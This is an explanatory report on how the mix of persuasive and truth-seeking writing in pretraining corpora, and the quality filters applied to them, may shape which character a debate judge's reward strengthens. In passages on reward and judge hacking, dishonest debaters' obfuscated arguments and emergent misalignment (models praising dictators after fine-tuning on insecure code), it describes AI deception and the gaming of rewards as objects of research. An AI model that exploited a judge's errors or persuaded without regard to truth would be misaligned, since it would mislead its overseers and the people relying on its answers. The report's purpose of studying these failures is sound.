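# Persuasive and truth-seeking characters in pretraining text, and which of them a debate judge's reward reaches

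## Background: characters in training text and the debate game

Large language models learn to write from text that people produced for different purposes. An encyclopedia editor wants an entry to be correct, while an advertiser wants a sale and a competitive debater wants the judge's vote. Some AI safety researchers propose training these models with a method called debate, in which two copies of a model argue before a judge and the copy that convinces the judge is rewarded. The model can already produce both truth-seeking and persuasive writing when this training begins, so it matters which kind the reward strengthens.

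### From text prediction to a judge's reward

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs a very large body of text, the corpus, through a neural network. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training then adjusts the network's parameters so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues whatever document it receives. Continuing documents well takes more than word statistics. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model cannot continue reliably without the multiplication algorithm. To continue an argument on a web forum, a model likewise needs some representation of what the participants want and how each writes.

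Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers format text as dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the model's parameters so that the Assistant's replies better match the developers' preferences. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scorer grades them, and training makes the highly graded replies more likely. The scorer may be a person, a reward model trained to predict people's ratings, or another language model acting as judge.

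The reward from such a judge can be a single number. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a judge model votes eight times on each solution to a mathematics problem, and if six votes go to the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75. The experimenters use the answer key only to measure accuracy, not to set the reward. A judge with systematic errors therefore rewards text that exploits them. Researchers call this reward hacking, or judge hacking when the errors are the judge's. Because the model being trained writes the replies, only arguments that it samples can be rewarded.

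### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the debate game as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, then a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever helps one agent hurts the other.

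"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents don't list every consideration about the two places. They follow a single line of objection and reply until they reach a statement that the judge can assess. If both agents play well, how that line ends is evidence about all the lines they left out.

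The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, an agent that expects a capable opponent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question, and they support it with an analogy from complexity theory. Suppose the judge is an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. It can solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking one agent's answer. If two agents debate optimally for enough rounds, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, which is generally believed to be a far larger class and contains all the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

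That theorem depends entirely on optimal play. A training run begins with the arguments the model already tends to produce, and it may stop well short of the optimum. The one experiment in the 2018 paper could not test how those initial tendencies affect debate. Its players revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else, and with six pixels debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The players chose their pixels by tree search and had no pretraining, so they had no habits from human writing that could have helped or harmed the result.

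Irving and colleagues also distinguished their game from legal argument and ordinary competitive debate, because an agent may choose what to argue for and both agents may defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. They hoped that "convincing" would then come to mean subtle arguments and counterpoints instead of misleading salesmanship. They also worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a further difficulty, the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater builds a case whose flaw the opponent can only guess at and so cannot show to the judge. If debaters can produce such arguments at will, refuting a lie is harder than telling one after all.

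Many later experiments assign each debater a side. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave two human debaters a science fiction story that the judge had not read. They told one to defend the correct answer to a question about the story and the other to defend a wrong answer. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues to the judge and has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges' accuracy did not differ between the two formats.

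Michael and colleagues present consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators who cannot tell true from false reward whatever sounds true. Their error counts fit that description. In 52% of the judges' errors in human consultancy, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, while 46% of the errors in human debate came from an honest debater who missed a point. With more skill, consultants should get better at obscuring evidence and honest debaters should miss fewer points. However, the study did not train any participants by reward, so it compares the two formats with fixed participants and does not show what either would do to a model over thousands of updates. Not every experiment with a lone model is consultancy. In the single-player baseline of Kenton and colleagues, for example, the solver has no assigned side and may give any answer.

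### The persona selection model

This report discusses characters, rather than just more or less persuasive sentences, because of the persona selection model. According to Marks and colleagues, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas (real people, fictional figures, even AI systems from fiction), and post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. They do not claim the idea is new. Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus in 2022, and Shanahan and colleagues in 2023, had already described language models as simulators of many characters.

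Formally, *the persona selection model* treats pretraining as teaching a probability distribution over personas and each later training example as evidence about which persona is speaking. Training the model to give reply y to input x shifts probability toward hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted y and away from the others. The model still has a distribution over personas after post-training, so a conversation can shift it again. The model can also learn new skills in post-training. For example, no one in the pretraining corpus knew a particular company's syntax for calling software tools, but on this account the model learns that the Assistant knows it.

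The most striking evidence is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned an aligned model on examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives their rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The persona selection model can explain both results if the fine-tuned model generalises to the sort of person who would write the examples. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a customer's program is probably malicious, or at least careless of harm, while someone who writes the same code for a class is a teacher.

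Marks and colleagues compare this with a child who plays a bully in a school play. Applause for the performance teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully. Similarly, if a debate prompt openly assigns a side, a one-sided argument is weaker evidence that the writer is generally dishonest than the same argument would be if nobody had asked for it.

Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion, but it has gaps. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf isolated a small set of internal directions in a 14-billion-parameter model that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the untouched model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. However, Nadaf started from a model that had already been post-trained, so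 the experiment cannot show that pretraining created the directions. It also failed to reproduce the contrast with the security course in the model's actual answers, since the "educational" versions misbehaved at least as often.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for traits such as "evil" and "sycophantic" from a 7-billion-parameter model after only 0.22% of its pretraining. These directions still steered the finished assistant, which is good evidence that some characters exist before post-training. The four traits in the study did not include persuasion or truth-seeking.

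Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. They had GPT-4o answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 different people. Before fine-tuning, 19% of the answers were at the ends of the rating scale. That share rose to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. Reward training may therefore make a model's characters less distinct as well as select among them, although a debate reward differs from the fine-tuning in this study and could leave the characters distinct.

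Marks and colleagues do not know how complete their account is. They consider two extremes: the network might have goals of its own and merely act the Assistant, or it might work like an operating system, with every goal belonging to some simulated character. In between, they describe a "router", a simple mechanism that switches to whichever character earns reward. A model trained to hold users' attention could do so this way without simulating any character who wants their attention. A debater might likewise sound like a scholar to one judge and a barrister to another, in which case the reward would not have selected any single character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the same work, adds that models may become less like personas as post-training grows longer and more intensive. Debate training adds to post-training, so it may have the same effect.

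### Two characters, and two ways to favour one

A persuasive character chooses its text for the effect on the audience, whether or not the text is true. A truth-seeking character chooses its text to get the matter right, and includes evidence against its own view. Style is a poor guide to which of these aims governs the choice of words. A defence lawyer who states only accurate facts but picks the ones that help her client is an honest advocate, but a persuasive character by this definition. A physician who explains a treatment with one vivid case, because patients remember it, is a persuasive expert, but he is still seeking the truth if he would drop the case on learning that it was unrepresentative. A patient, neutral-sounding article on diet that leaves out the trials its sponsor disliked is persuasive text, like an advertisement, even though it reads like an encyclopedia entry.

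The truth-seeking and persuasive writers differ in how they treat strong contrary evidence. The truth-seeking writer reports it, while the persuasive writer does so only if it helps, for instance by making the rest look candid. This difference is often invisible in a debate, because both may write the same paragraph when arguing the correct side, and the judge's reward is then the same for both. They write differently when the debater holds the wrong side or when the evidence is mixed.

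Which of the two a model starts from depends partly on share, the fraction of the training text that each kind of character wrote. It also depends on salience, meaning how strongly a given cue points to one of them. Few pages on the web are sonnets, yet a request for a sonnet rarely brings back a news report. For an idealised base model that predicts its corpus perfectly, Bayes' rule combines the two:

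P(character | prompt) ∝ P(character) × P(prompt | character)

The first factor on the right is the character's share of the corpus. The second is how often that character's text follows such a prompt, and salience is the ratio of this second factor between two characters. As an invented example, suppose persuasive characters wrote 5% of a corpus and truth-seeking characters wrote 95%, and a phrase like "win the debate" precedes persuasive text fifty times as often per page. After that phrase, the odds are 5 × 50 to 95 × 1, so the persuasive character has a probability of about 72% despite its small share. This probability, before any reward, is the character's prior weight for that prompt.

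Actual debate prompts contain cues of this sort. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reproduces one in which the model is an expert debater who must use both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric, may not concede, and has winning as its primary objective. Kenton and colleagues wrote two prompts for the critic in their debates. The "Honest Broker" prompt instructs it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, while the "Incentive-Aligned" prompt instructs it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Both prompts go to the same network, trained on the same corpus, so any difference in how the critic starts out is due to the cue. The network had already been through supervised fine-tuning, as debaters usually have. The Bayesian sum is only a rough guide to such a model, because fine-tuning has already made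 the Assistant character much more likely than the others.

The argument that the corpus decides which debater emerges can now be stated as a chain of four claims:

1. Persuasive and truth-seeking writers each supplied some share of the pretraining text.
2. From that mixture the model forms characters distinct enough for a cue to bring out one without the other.
3. A debate prompt, acting on the model as post-training left it, gives each character a prior weight.
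4. The judge's reward raises the weight of the character that wins more often, starting from that prior weight.

The chain can fail at any of these points. If the model learns one blended way of arguing, there is no separate truth-seeking character for the reward to reinforce. If the model strongly associates the word "debater" with persuasion, even a large change in the corpus may barely change the prior weight. A judge who reliably catches falsehoods could raise a truth-seeking character from a low starting weight, provided the character appears in the model's samples often enough to win some debates.

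## How much persuasive and explanatory text the corpora contain

Persuasive and truth-seeking characters differ in their aims, which are hard to identify from a web page. The available counts therefore use register, which is easier to recognise. Corpus linguists define registers as varieties of text that differ in situation and purpose, such as news, instructions or advertising. Register is an imperfect stand-in for character, but it gives a first estimate of each character's share because people who write advertisements mostly want a sale, while people who write repair instructions mostly want the repair to work.

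### Registers and formats on the web

Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, mainly Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of more than 300 billion pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the typical training corpus at between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) give a count by register for the English part of HPLT v2, a dataset that draws on Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. A classifier had already assigned the documents to nine main registers. Myntti and colleagues chose the version with duplicates removed but little other cleaning, because cleaning rules might remove some registers more than others.

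| Register | Typical text | Tokens (billions) | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 | 24% |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 | 19% |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 | 15% |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 416 | 15% |
| Interactive discussion | Discussion forums | 314 | 11% |
| Machine translation | Machine-translated pages | 306 | 11% |
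| How-to instructions | Recipes, instructions | 100 | 4% |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 | 1% |
| Lyrical | Songs, poems | 20 | 1% |

The last column gives each count as a share of the sum of all nine. These shares are approximate because a document can have several register labels or none. For example, the classifier labelled 70 billion tokens as both instructions and informational description. One subregister, "description", which covers descriptions of a thing or a person, has 781 billion tokens, more than the 695 billion in its parent register, informational description. Myntti and colleagues dropped some extremely long documents, mostly from the parent register, but these made up less than 0.3% of the data and cannot account for a gap of 86 billion tokens. The parent's row may leave out hybrid documents that the subregister's row includes.

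The ratio of persuasive to explanatory text on the web depends on whether opinion counts as persuasive. If only informational persuasion counts as persuasive, and description and instructions count as explanatory, the ratio is 421 to 795, or about 0.53. If opinion is also counted as persuasive, the ratio rises to 1.05.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) took a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, after rule-based cleaning and deduplication, and assigned each page one of 24 formats. Personal blogs are the largest format, at 22.9% of tokens, and product pages are second, at 11.5%. Adding spam and advertisements (2.2%), organisations' news and press releases (3.4%) and organisations' "about" pages (1.7%) to product pages gives 18.8% for promotional text in a broad sense. Explanatory formats together make up 11.7%, with knowledge articles and tutorials at 3.6% each,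 academic writing at 2.7%, and question-and-answer forums, documentation and FAQ pages at 1.8% combined. The ratio of promotional to explanatory text is therefore about 1.6 to 1.

The two classifications give roughly similar figures for selling. Informational persuasion is about 15% of the HPLT text, and product pages and advertisements are 13.7% of the Common Crawl sample. The figures for explaining differ more, at 28% by register and less than half that by format. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how the categories are defined. Wettig and colleagues reserve "knowledge article" for text in a neutral style from a moderated platform, such as Wikipedia, or another reputable source. They warn in their guidelines that an organisation's "about" page can resemble a knowledge article but is unverified and may contain self-promotion. A register classifier could easily label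 the same page as description, since it describes the organisation.

Blogs pose a similar problem. The register scheme divides them between narrative and opinion, whereas Wettig and colleagues put nearly all blogs in one format for personal experiences and opinions. Neither scheme distinguishes a blogger who has weighed the evidence on fasting from one who sells a fasting course.

The register labels derive from the hand-labelled Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE). Egbert, Biber and Davies built it in 2015 to represent the full range of English web text, because earlier studies had started from a fixed list of registers that researchers presumed to be typical. The HPLT classifier was trained on a multilingual version with nine main registers and 25 subregisters. The HPLT figures therefore extrapolate the CORE annotators' judgments to trillions of tokens, so agreement between the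 two would not independently confirm either. CORE's scheme has an advantage over the 24 formats because it can label a page as both informing and persuading.

Classifier error adds further uncertainty. To label formats at scale, Wettig and colleagues trained a small model to reproduce the labels of a much larger one, Llama-3.1-405B. On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the small one matched it 91.8% of the time overall and 80.5% of the time for the hardest format. But the large model reached that confidence on only 79% of pages. The other 21% plausibly include many disguised advertisements and partisan explainers, which matter most for telling persuasive writers from truth-seeking ones.

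### Courts, parliaments and debate tournaments

Advertising is plentiful but not much like a debate, since nobody answers an advertisement on the same page. Text in which two sides argue before someone who must decide is closer to the debate game and much scarcer.

Gao and colleagues listed the size of each part of the Pile, an 825-gibibyte corpus they released in 2020. US court opinions take up about 51 gibibytes, or 6% of the total, and European Parliament proceedings take up less than 5 gibibytes. At roughly four bytes per token, the court opinions come to about 14 billion tokens. The same text would be 7% of a 200-billion-token corpus and 0.07% of a 20-trillion-token one. The supply of legal text is limited, so its share shrinks as developers add more web text, unless they repeat the legal text.

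Competitive debate supplies even less text. In 2024, Roush and colleagues released *OpenDebateEvidence*, a collection of more than 3.5 million documents from American debate competitions. Even at 1,000 tokens each, they would total 3.5 billion tokens, less than 0.02% of the largest corpora.

The web classifications give only upper limits for other adversarial genres. Transcripts of spoken language make up 2.5% of the tokens in Wettig and colleagues' sample, but they include podcasts, films and lectures as well as court hearings and political speeches. Comment sections and discussion forums make up 8.3%, and only some of them contain sustained argument. Common Crawl also leaves out pages that require a login, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* points out, and with them much of social media. A model trained only on Common Crawl therefore misses a good deal of everyday political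 argument.

A model could also learn different things from these genres. An advocate writes a legal brief to argue one side, while a judge writes a court opinion that reports both sides' arguments and weighs them. The Pile's legal text consists of opinions, so it contains far more writing by judges than its origin in adversarial trials might suggest. Debate evidence consists of passages that debaters cut from books, journals and newspapers and chose because they help their side. A careful economist may have written a passage that a debater selected to win a round.

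These genres can matter even if their shares are small. Mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl, according to *Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025), which describes a labelled dataset of 24 trillion tokens. Developers still build special collections of mathematical text because it is valuable for reasoning. The right prompt can also make a model produce a rare genre, such as the sonnet.

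### What quality filters remove

Developers usually remove duplicates and garbled pages from a crawl before training on it, and most now also score the remaining pages with a quality classifier and keep the best. Two such filters, both from 2024, have become standard in open research. For FineWeb-Edu, a large language model rated a sample of pages for educational value, and a small classifier learned to reproduce its ratings. The DCLM filter scores pages by their resemblance to a reference collection, mostly conversations with GPT-4 and posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. DCLM kept the top 10% of documents.

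Both filters change the share of persuasive text a great deal, though neither targets it. In an invented example, marketing is 20% of the raw text and explanation is 25%, so the ratio of marketing to explanation is 0.8. If a filter keeps 5% of the marketing and 30% of the explanation, 1 token of marketing and 7.5 tokens of explanation remain from every 100 tokens of raw text, and the ratio falls to 0.13.

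Wettig and colleagues measured a change of about this size. They used each filter to select 30 billion tokens from their sample of 200 billion and compared the formats before and after. All figures are percentages of tokens.

| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Organisations' news and "about" pages | 5.1 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
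| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Tutorials | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Q&A forums, documentation, FAQs | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| Essays, editorials and other nonfiction | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |

The first three rows are promotional formats and the next four are explanatory. The ratio of promotional to explanatory text falls from 1.6 before filtering to about 0.25 with FineWeb-Edu and 0.23 with DCLM, a drop of more than sixfold in both cases. The figures imply that the DCLM filter, which kept only 15% of all tokens, retained about 4% of product-page text and 29% of knowledge-article text, close to the invented rates above. The implied rates for FineWeb-Edu are about 5% and 63%.

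The filters affect text in which people argue with each other quite differently from advertising. Essays and editorials gain share under both filters. The share of comment sections falls under FineWeb-Edu but grows by half under DCLM, and political topics rise from 7.9% of the text to 12.4% under DCLM. Before filtering, promotional text made up 18.8% of the text, and comments and nonfiction together made up 14.9%. After DCLM filtering, promotional text falls to 5.1%, and comments and nonfiction rise to 23.4%. A lot of that 23.4% is obituaries, memoirs and small talk rather than argument. But the filters seem mainly to remove promotional text and keep argumentative text, which is more like a debate prompt.

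The filters also choose among the pages within each format. To measure this, Wettig and colleagues trained models on data that copied a filter's mixture of topics and formats but sampled at random within each category. The copied mixture recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average benchmark gain but only 35% of DCLM's, so much of the DCLM filter's effect comes from which blog posts or tutorials it keeps. A table of formats therefore understates how much a filtered corpus differs from the raw web.

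Some marketing probably remains in the corpora because it looks like explanation. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to rate documents on 18 properties, including how far commercial interests compromise a document's objectivity. They examined 10,000 documents from each of the five quality tiers of Nemotron-CC, a large English web corpus. Even the "high" tier contained documents with heavy commercial bias and documents that were pure marketing. A single quality score combines several distinct properties, so a clear, well-organised and informative article can score well while promoting its publisher's product. The sponsored diet article from the previous section could pass a quality filter for this reason. The ratings should be read with some caution, because a language model supplied the reference labels and no human ratings served as a check.

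In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose pages the filters remove. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to identify the site's owner and subject, and ran ten quality and language filters on another page from the same site. One set of rules, first used for the Gopher language model, checks features such as length, repetition and the presence of common English words. It removed 40% of pages from online stores but only 19% of those from legal websites. Many store pages consist of product names and specifications, with few ordinary sentences to satisfy the rules.

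Commercial pages written in full sentences were much more likely to survive filtering. One filter scores pages by how predictable they are to a model trained on Wikipedia. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the top 10% of all pages by this score, 24% of pages on legal websites and 26% of pages by self-described litigators survived. Many of those pages presumably advertise a lawyer's services. The filter favors formal prose, which advocates write fluently, and does not measure whether the writer would report a fact that hurts the client.

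News did well for a different reason: people on Reddit and Wikipedia link to a lot of it. Three filters whose reference collections included pages linked from either site retained 27% to 32% of pages from news and media sites under the same 10% cut. A filter's definition of quality therefore reflects the habits of whichever community supplied the examples, and a developer who picks different examples gets a different mixture of writers.

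The English figures also may not hold for other languages. Idahl and colleagues compared six European languages in FineWeb-2, a corpus whose makers processed every language the same way. Commercial bias was one of the two properties that varied most between languages. A multilingual model's training text may therefore contain much more writing by advertisers in one language than in another.

In the earlier invented example, the phrase "win the debate" gave the persuasive character a prior weight of about 72%. Dividing its odds by six, to match the sixfold change in share, lowers that weight to 30%. This calculation assumes that the filter removes the same proportion of every kind of persuasive writing. But the filter was designed for another purpose and mostly removes product listings, which rarely follow the phrase "win the debate". Text by the essayists and commenters who do use such phrases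 largely remains. The effect on a debater's starting weights could therefore be much smaller than the effect on the corpus.

### Rewriting web pages as textbooks

Developers filter out most of a crawl, and they have also begun to rewrite pages. They ask a language model to restate a web page as, for instance, an encyclopedia passage or a set of questions and answers. This is now common enough to change the makeup of whole corpora. Su and colleagues generated 1.9 trillion of Nemotron-CC's 6.3 trillion tokens synthetically, largely by rephrasing web text. Idahl and colleagues cite BeyondWeb, a 2025 rephrasing project whose makers reported 7.7 times faster training.

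Rewriting moves text from the persuasive and opinion registers to the explanatory one, but it may not change the text's character in the same way. Suppose a supplement company's page cites the two trials in which its pill improved sleep and omits the five in which it had no effect. A faithful rewrite in textbook style would drop the exclamation marks and the discount code but still cite only the two favorable trials. Readers would see the same one-sided evidence without the promotional style as a warning. A corpus full of such passages would be classed as highly explanatory in any count of registers, but a model trained on it would still learn to select evidence one-sidedly.

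The rewriting model might instead correct the page. Developers usually train such models to be accurate and balanced, so the model could add that the evidence is mixed or leave out a claim it identifies as false. Rewriting would then increase the share of truth-seeking text as well as explanatory text. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by comparing a sample of rewritten pages with the full evidence on their subjects. Benchmark gains can't distinguish them, because both kinds of rewrite are cleaner and denser than the original.

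### Training on one register at a time

Myntti and colleagues also tested how training on each register affects a model's performance. They trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each register, for up to 100 billion tokens, and compared the models' average accuracy on nine multiple-choice benchmarks. The baseline was a model trained on a random sample of the whole dataset.

Persuasion was among the worst registers. The model trained on advertisements and commercial sites reached 39.3%, against 45.7% for the baseline, and only machine translation and song lyrics did worse. On one set of difficult science questions it scored below random guessing. Opinion came fourth at 44.7%, behind the hybrid of instructions and description (46.5%), the baseline and the description subregister (45.2%). It led how-to instructions by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The evaluation software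 reports a standard error of about three points for its own version of the average, so the order of the top few models is uncertain, but the gap between persuasion and the baseline is less likely to be due to chance.

Opinion text also helped when mixed with other kinds of text. A model trained on equal parts of hybrid, how-to and description text scored 46.6%, and one with opinion as a fourth equal part scored 47.5%, the best result in the study. The gain was especially clear on questions that need everyday knowledge. This may be because people who review restaurants or complain about relatives mention many facts about ordinary life that encyclopedias leave out.

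These benchmarks test sentence completion, physical and social common sense, school science and general knowledge. None requires a model to defend a position or gives it a reason to hide a fact. The persuasion model's low score shows that product pages teach little science. Neither that score nor the high score for opinion shows how honest the models are. Testing character would require giving the same thirteen models mixed evidence and a side to defend, then counting how often each one reported the evidence against its side. Models of this size might write too poorly for the count to mean much.

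The results help predict what developers will keep, since a developer who selects data for benchmark scores has good reason to cut advertising and some reason to keep opinion. Wettig and colleagues automated this kind of selection by training 512 very small models on different mixtures and using the results to predict the best mixture for two popular benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of common sense. The predicted mixture contained no spam or user reviews and only 5.3% product pages, but 20.3% tutorials and 16.9% academic writing. Its ratio of promotional to explanatory formats is about 0.15, lower than with either filter. Commercial pressure for capable models therefore favors removing advertising from the corpus even when nobody is concerned about persuasion. The exclusion of user reviews is hard to reconcile with the opinion register's good results, and whether such text helps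 may depend as much on the benchmark as on the text.

### From tokens to characters

One document can contain several characters, so shares of tokens don't measure shares of characters. A news report on a trial quotes the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, and a model has to predict their words as well as the reporter's. The counts above assign all those tokens to news. Novels contain swindlers, and histories reproduce propaganda to explain it. A corpus with hardly any advertising would still include many persuasive speakers in text written by other people, often with a narrator who points out what the speaker is doing. Such passages may be unusually informative about persuasive characters because they include the motive, which an advertisement leaves out.

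The 416 billion tokens of opinion contain both persuasive and truth-seeking characters in unknown proportion, so the amount of opinion doesn't measure dishonesty either. Many reviewers and essayists with strong views still report the best evidence against them, and a sincere preacher may still choose examples for their effect on the congregation. Because counting opinion as persuasive doubles the ratio of persuasive to explanatory text, this unknown proportion is the largest uncertainty in the estimate for the unfiltered web. Sampling a few thousand opinion pages and checking how the writers treat contrary evidence could reduce it. This would be slow but not technically difficult.

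All these figures describe open datasets. *Essential-Web v1.0* notes that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, rarely disclose the composition of their training data, and that disclosure is declining as the datasets grow. Lucy and colleagues found many published descriptions of data filtering too vague for others to reproduce the filtering. The makers of the most capable models may license books and archives that no crawl contains, repeat some sources several times, or add documents written to shape the model's character. If their filters resemble the open ones, overt advertising is probably a small part of their training data, at most a few percent of the web text by the DCLM figures and somewhat more by the FineWeb-Edu figures. One-sided argument in good prose passes the same filters easily, and the open datasets don't allow a comparable estimate of how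 much there is.

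## How a model forms separate characters from mixed text

A model trained on both persuasive and explanatory text could represent the writers as two distinct characters, or it could learn one blended way of arguing that is a little promotional and a little candid. The outcome depends on which features of the text occur together and how much tracking them improves the model's predictions. Even an exact count of each kind of text would not be enough to predict it.

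### Why inferring the writer improves prediction

Suppose that each document comes from one of several characters, such as a seller, a reporter or a careful expert. The probability of a text is then a weighted sum over the characters:

p(text) = Σ_c w_c p(text | c)

The weight w_c is character c's share of the corpus, and p(text | c) is the probability that this character would write the text. The same sum applies to each token that the model predicts:

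p(next token | text so far) = Σ_c P(c | text so far) × p(next token | text so far, c)

The documents aren't labeled by character, so the model has to infer the writer from the text. Before the first word, the weight on each character is w_c, and each word shifts it. After "order now while stocks last", nearly all the weight is on sellers, so ignoring how an encyclopedia editor would continue barely hurts the model's predictions.

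Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculated what this inference is worth in a very simple case. Each example in their toy corpus states two facts, for instance France's capital and Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that ignores the first fact must give the correct second answer a probability of about ρ every time. A model that checks the first fact can tell which kind of example it has. If there are very many possible answers, this lowers its average prediction error on the second answer by

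H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits, where the error on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The saving is 1 bit when half the examples are true, 0.29 bits when 95% are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are. Training therefore favours the inference even if one kind of writer is rare, but only weakly. With 99% true examples, a small transformer memorised the facts within 1,000 batches and took about 7,500 to separate true from false examples internally.

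A model can learn two characters as distinct only if each character's features vary together across many documents. Suppose half of all documents use urgent language and half leave out contrary evidence. If these features are independent, urgent language doesn't help predict an omission. If 90% of the urgent documents leave evidence out and only 10% of the calm ones do, knowing the tone reduces the uncertainty about the omission from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. A model that represents the two features as a bundle then predicts better, and a large enough bundle of such features is a character.

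The formula doesn't determine the number of characters. A model could learn supplement sellers and car dealers separately and never form a general persuader. A general persuader helps only with text that the specific characters don't cover, such as text by a seller of an unfamiliar product who writes much like other sellers.

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. Only 2.1% of the events were marked certainly false, but two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence about liars, because labels of this type describe how an article presents an event. An accurate sentence such as "the talks did not take place" would count as false, so the figure may mainly show that denials cluster.

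### The truthful-persona hypothesis

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group writers by reliability. The proposal is meant to explain why a model's internal activations distinguish true statements from false ones, although the model learns from both the US public health agency CDC and the conspiracy site InfoWars, with no labels for truth. In this account, each source is an agent with its own beliefs and style. Reliable agents share some features, perhaps a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and so form a truthful persona. Since no agent is right about everything, the persona connects true statements on different subjects. Under this hypothesis, a model infers the persona from context and writes accordingly, but it can do this only if the truthful writers in its corpus share features.

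Joshi and colleagues tested whether a question alone can predict if a model's answer will be true. They used Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, and the best reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of about 65%. The probes improved as the model processed more of the question, and were at chance on the instruction that preceded every question. So something in the question already makes a true or a false answer more likely. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it could be the question's style or a false assumption in it, either of which is much less than a full character.

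They then fine-tuned Alpaca on some of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on 164 others that shared no facts with them. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human raters | Other misconceptions, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
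| TriviaQA (general questions) | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO (general questions) | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Ordinary question-answering data did not help, so practice with the format cannot explain the gain. The improvement also carried over to whole categories held out of training, such as health and law. A quarter of the training examples worked as well as all of them, which fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out a persona the model already has.

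However, "No" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model can improve its score by learning to reject the premise. To check for this, the last column shows results on 83 questions from a different dataset. On those questions, training on true answers raised truthfulness by 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10, while training on false answers lowered it by 23, so the experiment is stronger evidence that untruthfulness spreads than that truthfulness does.

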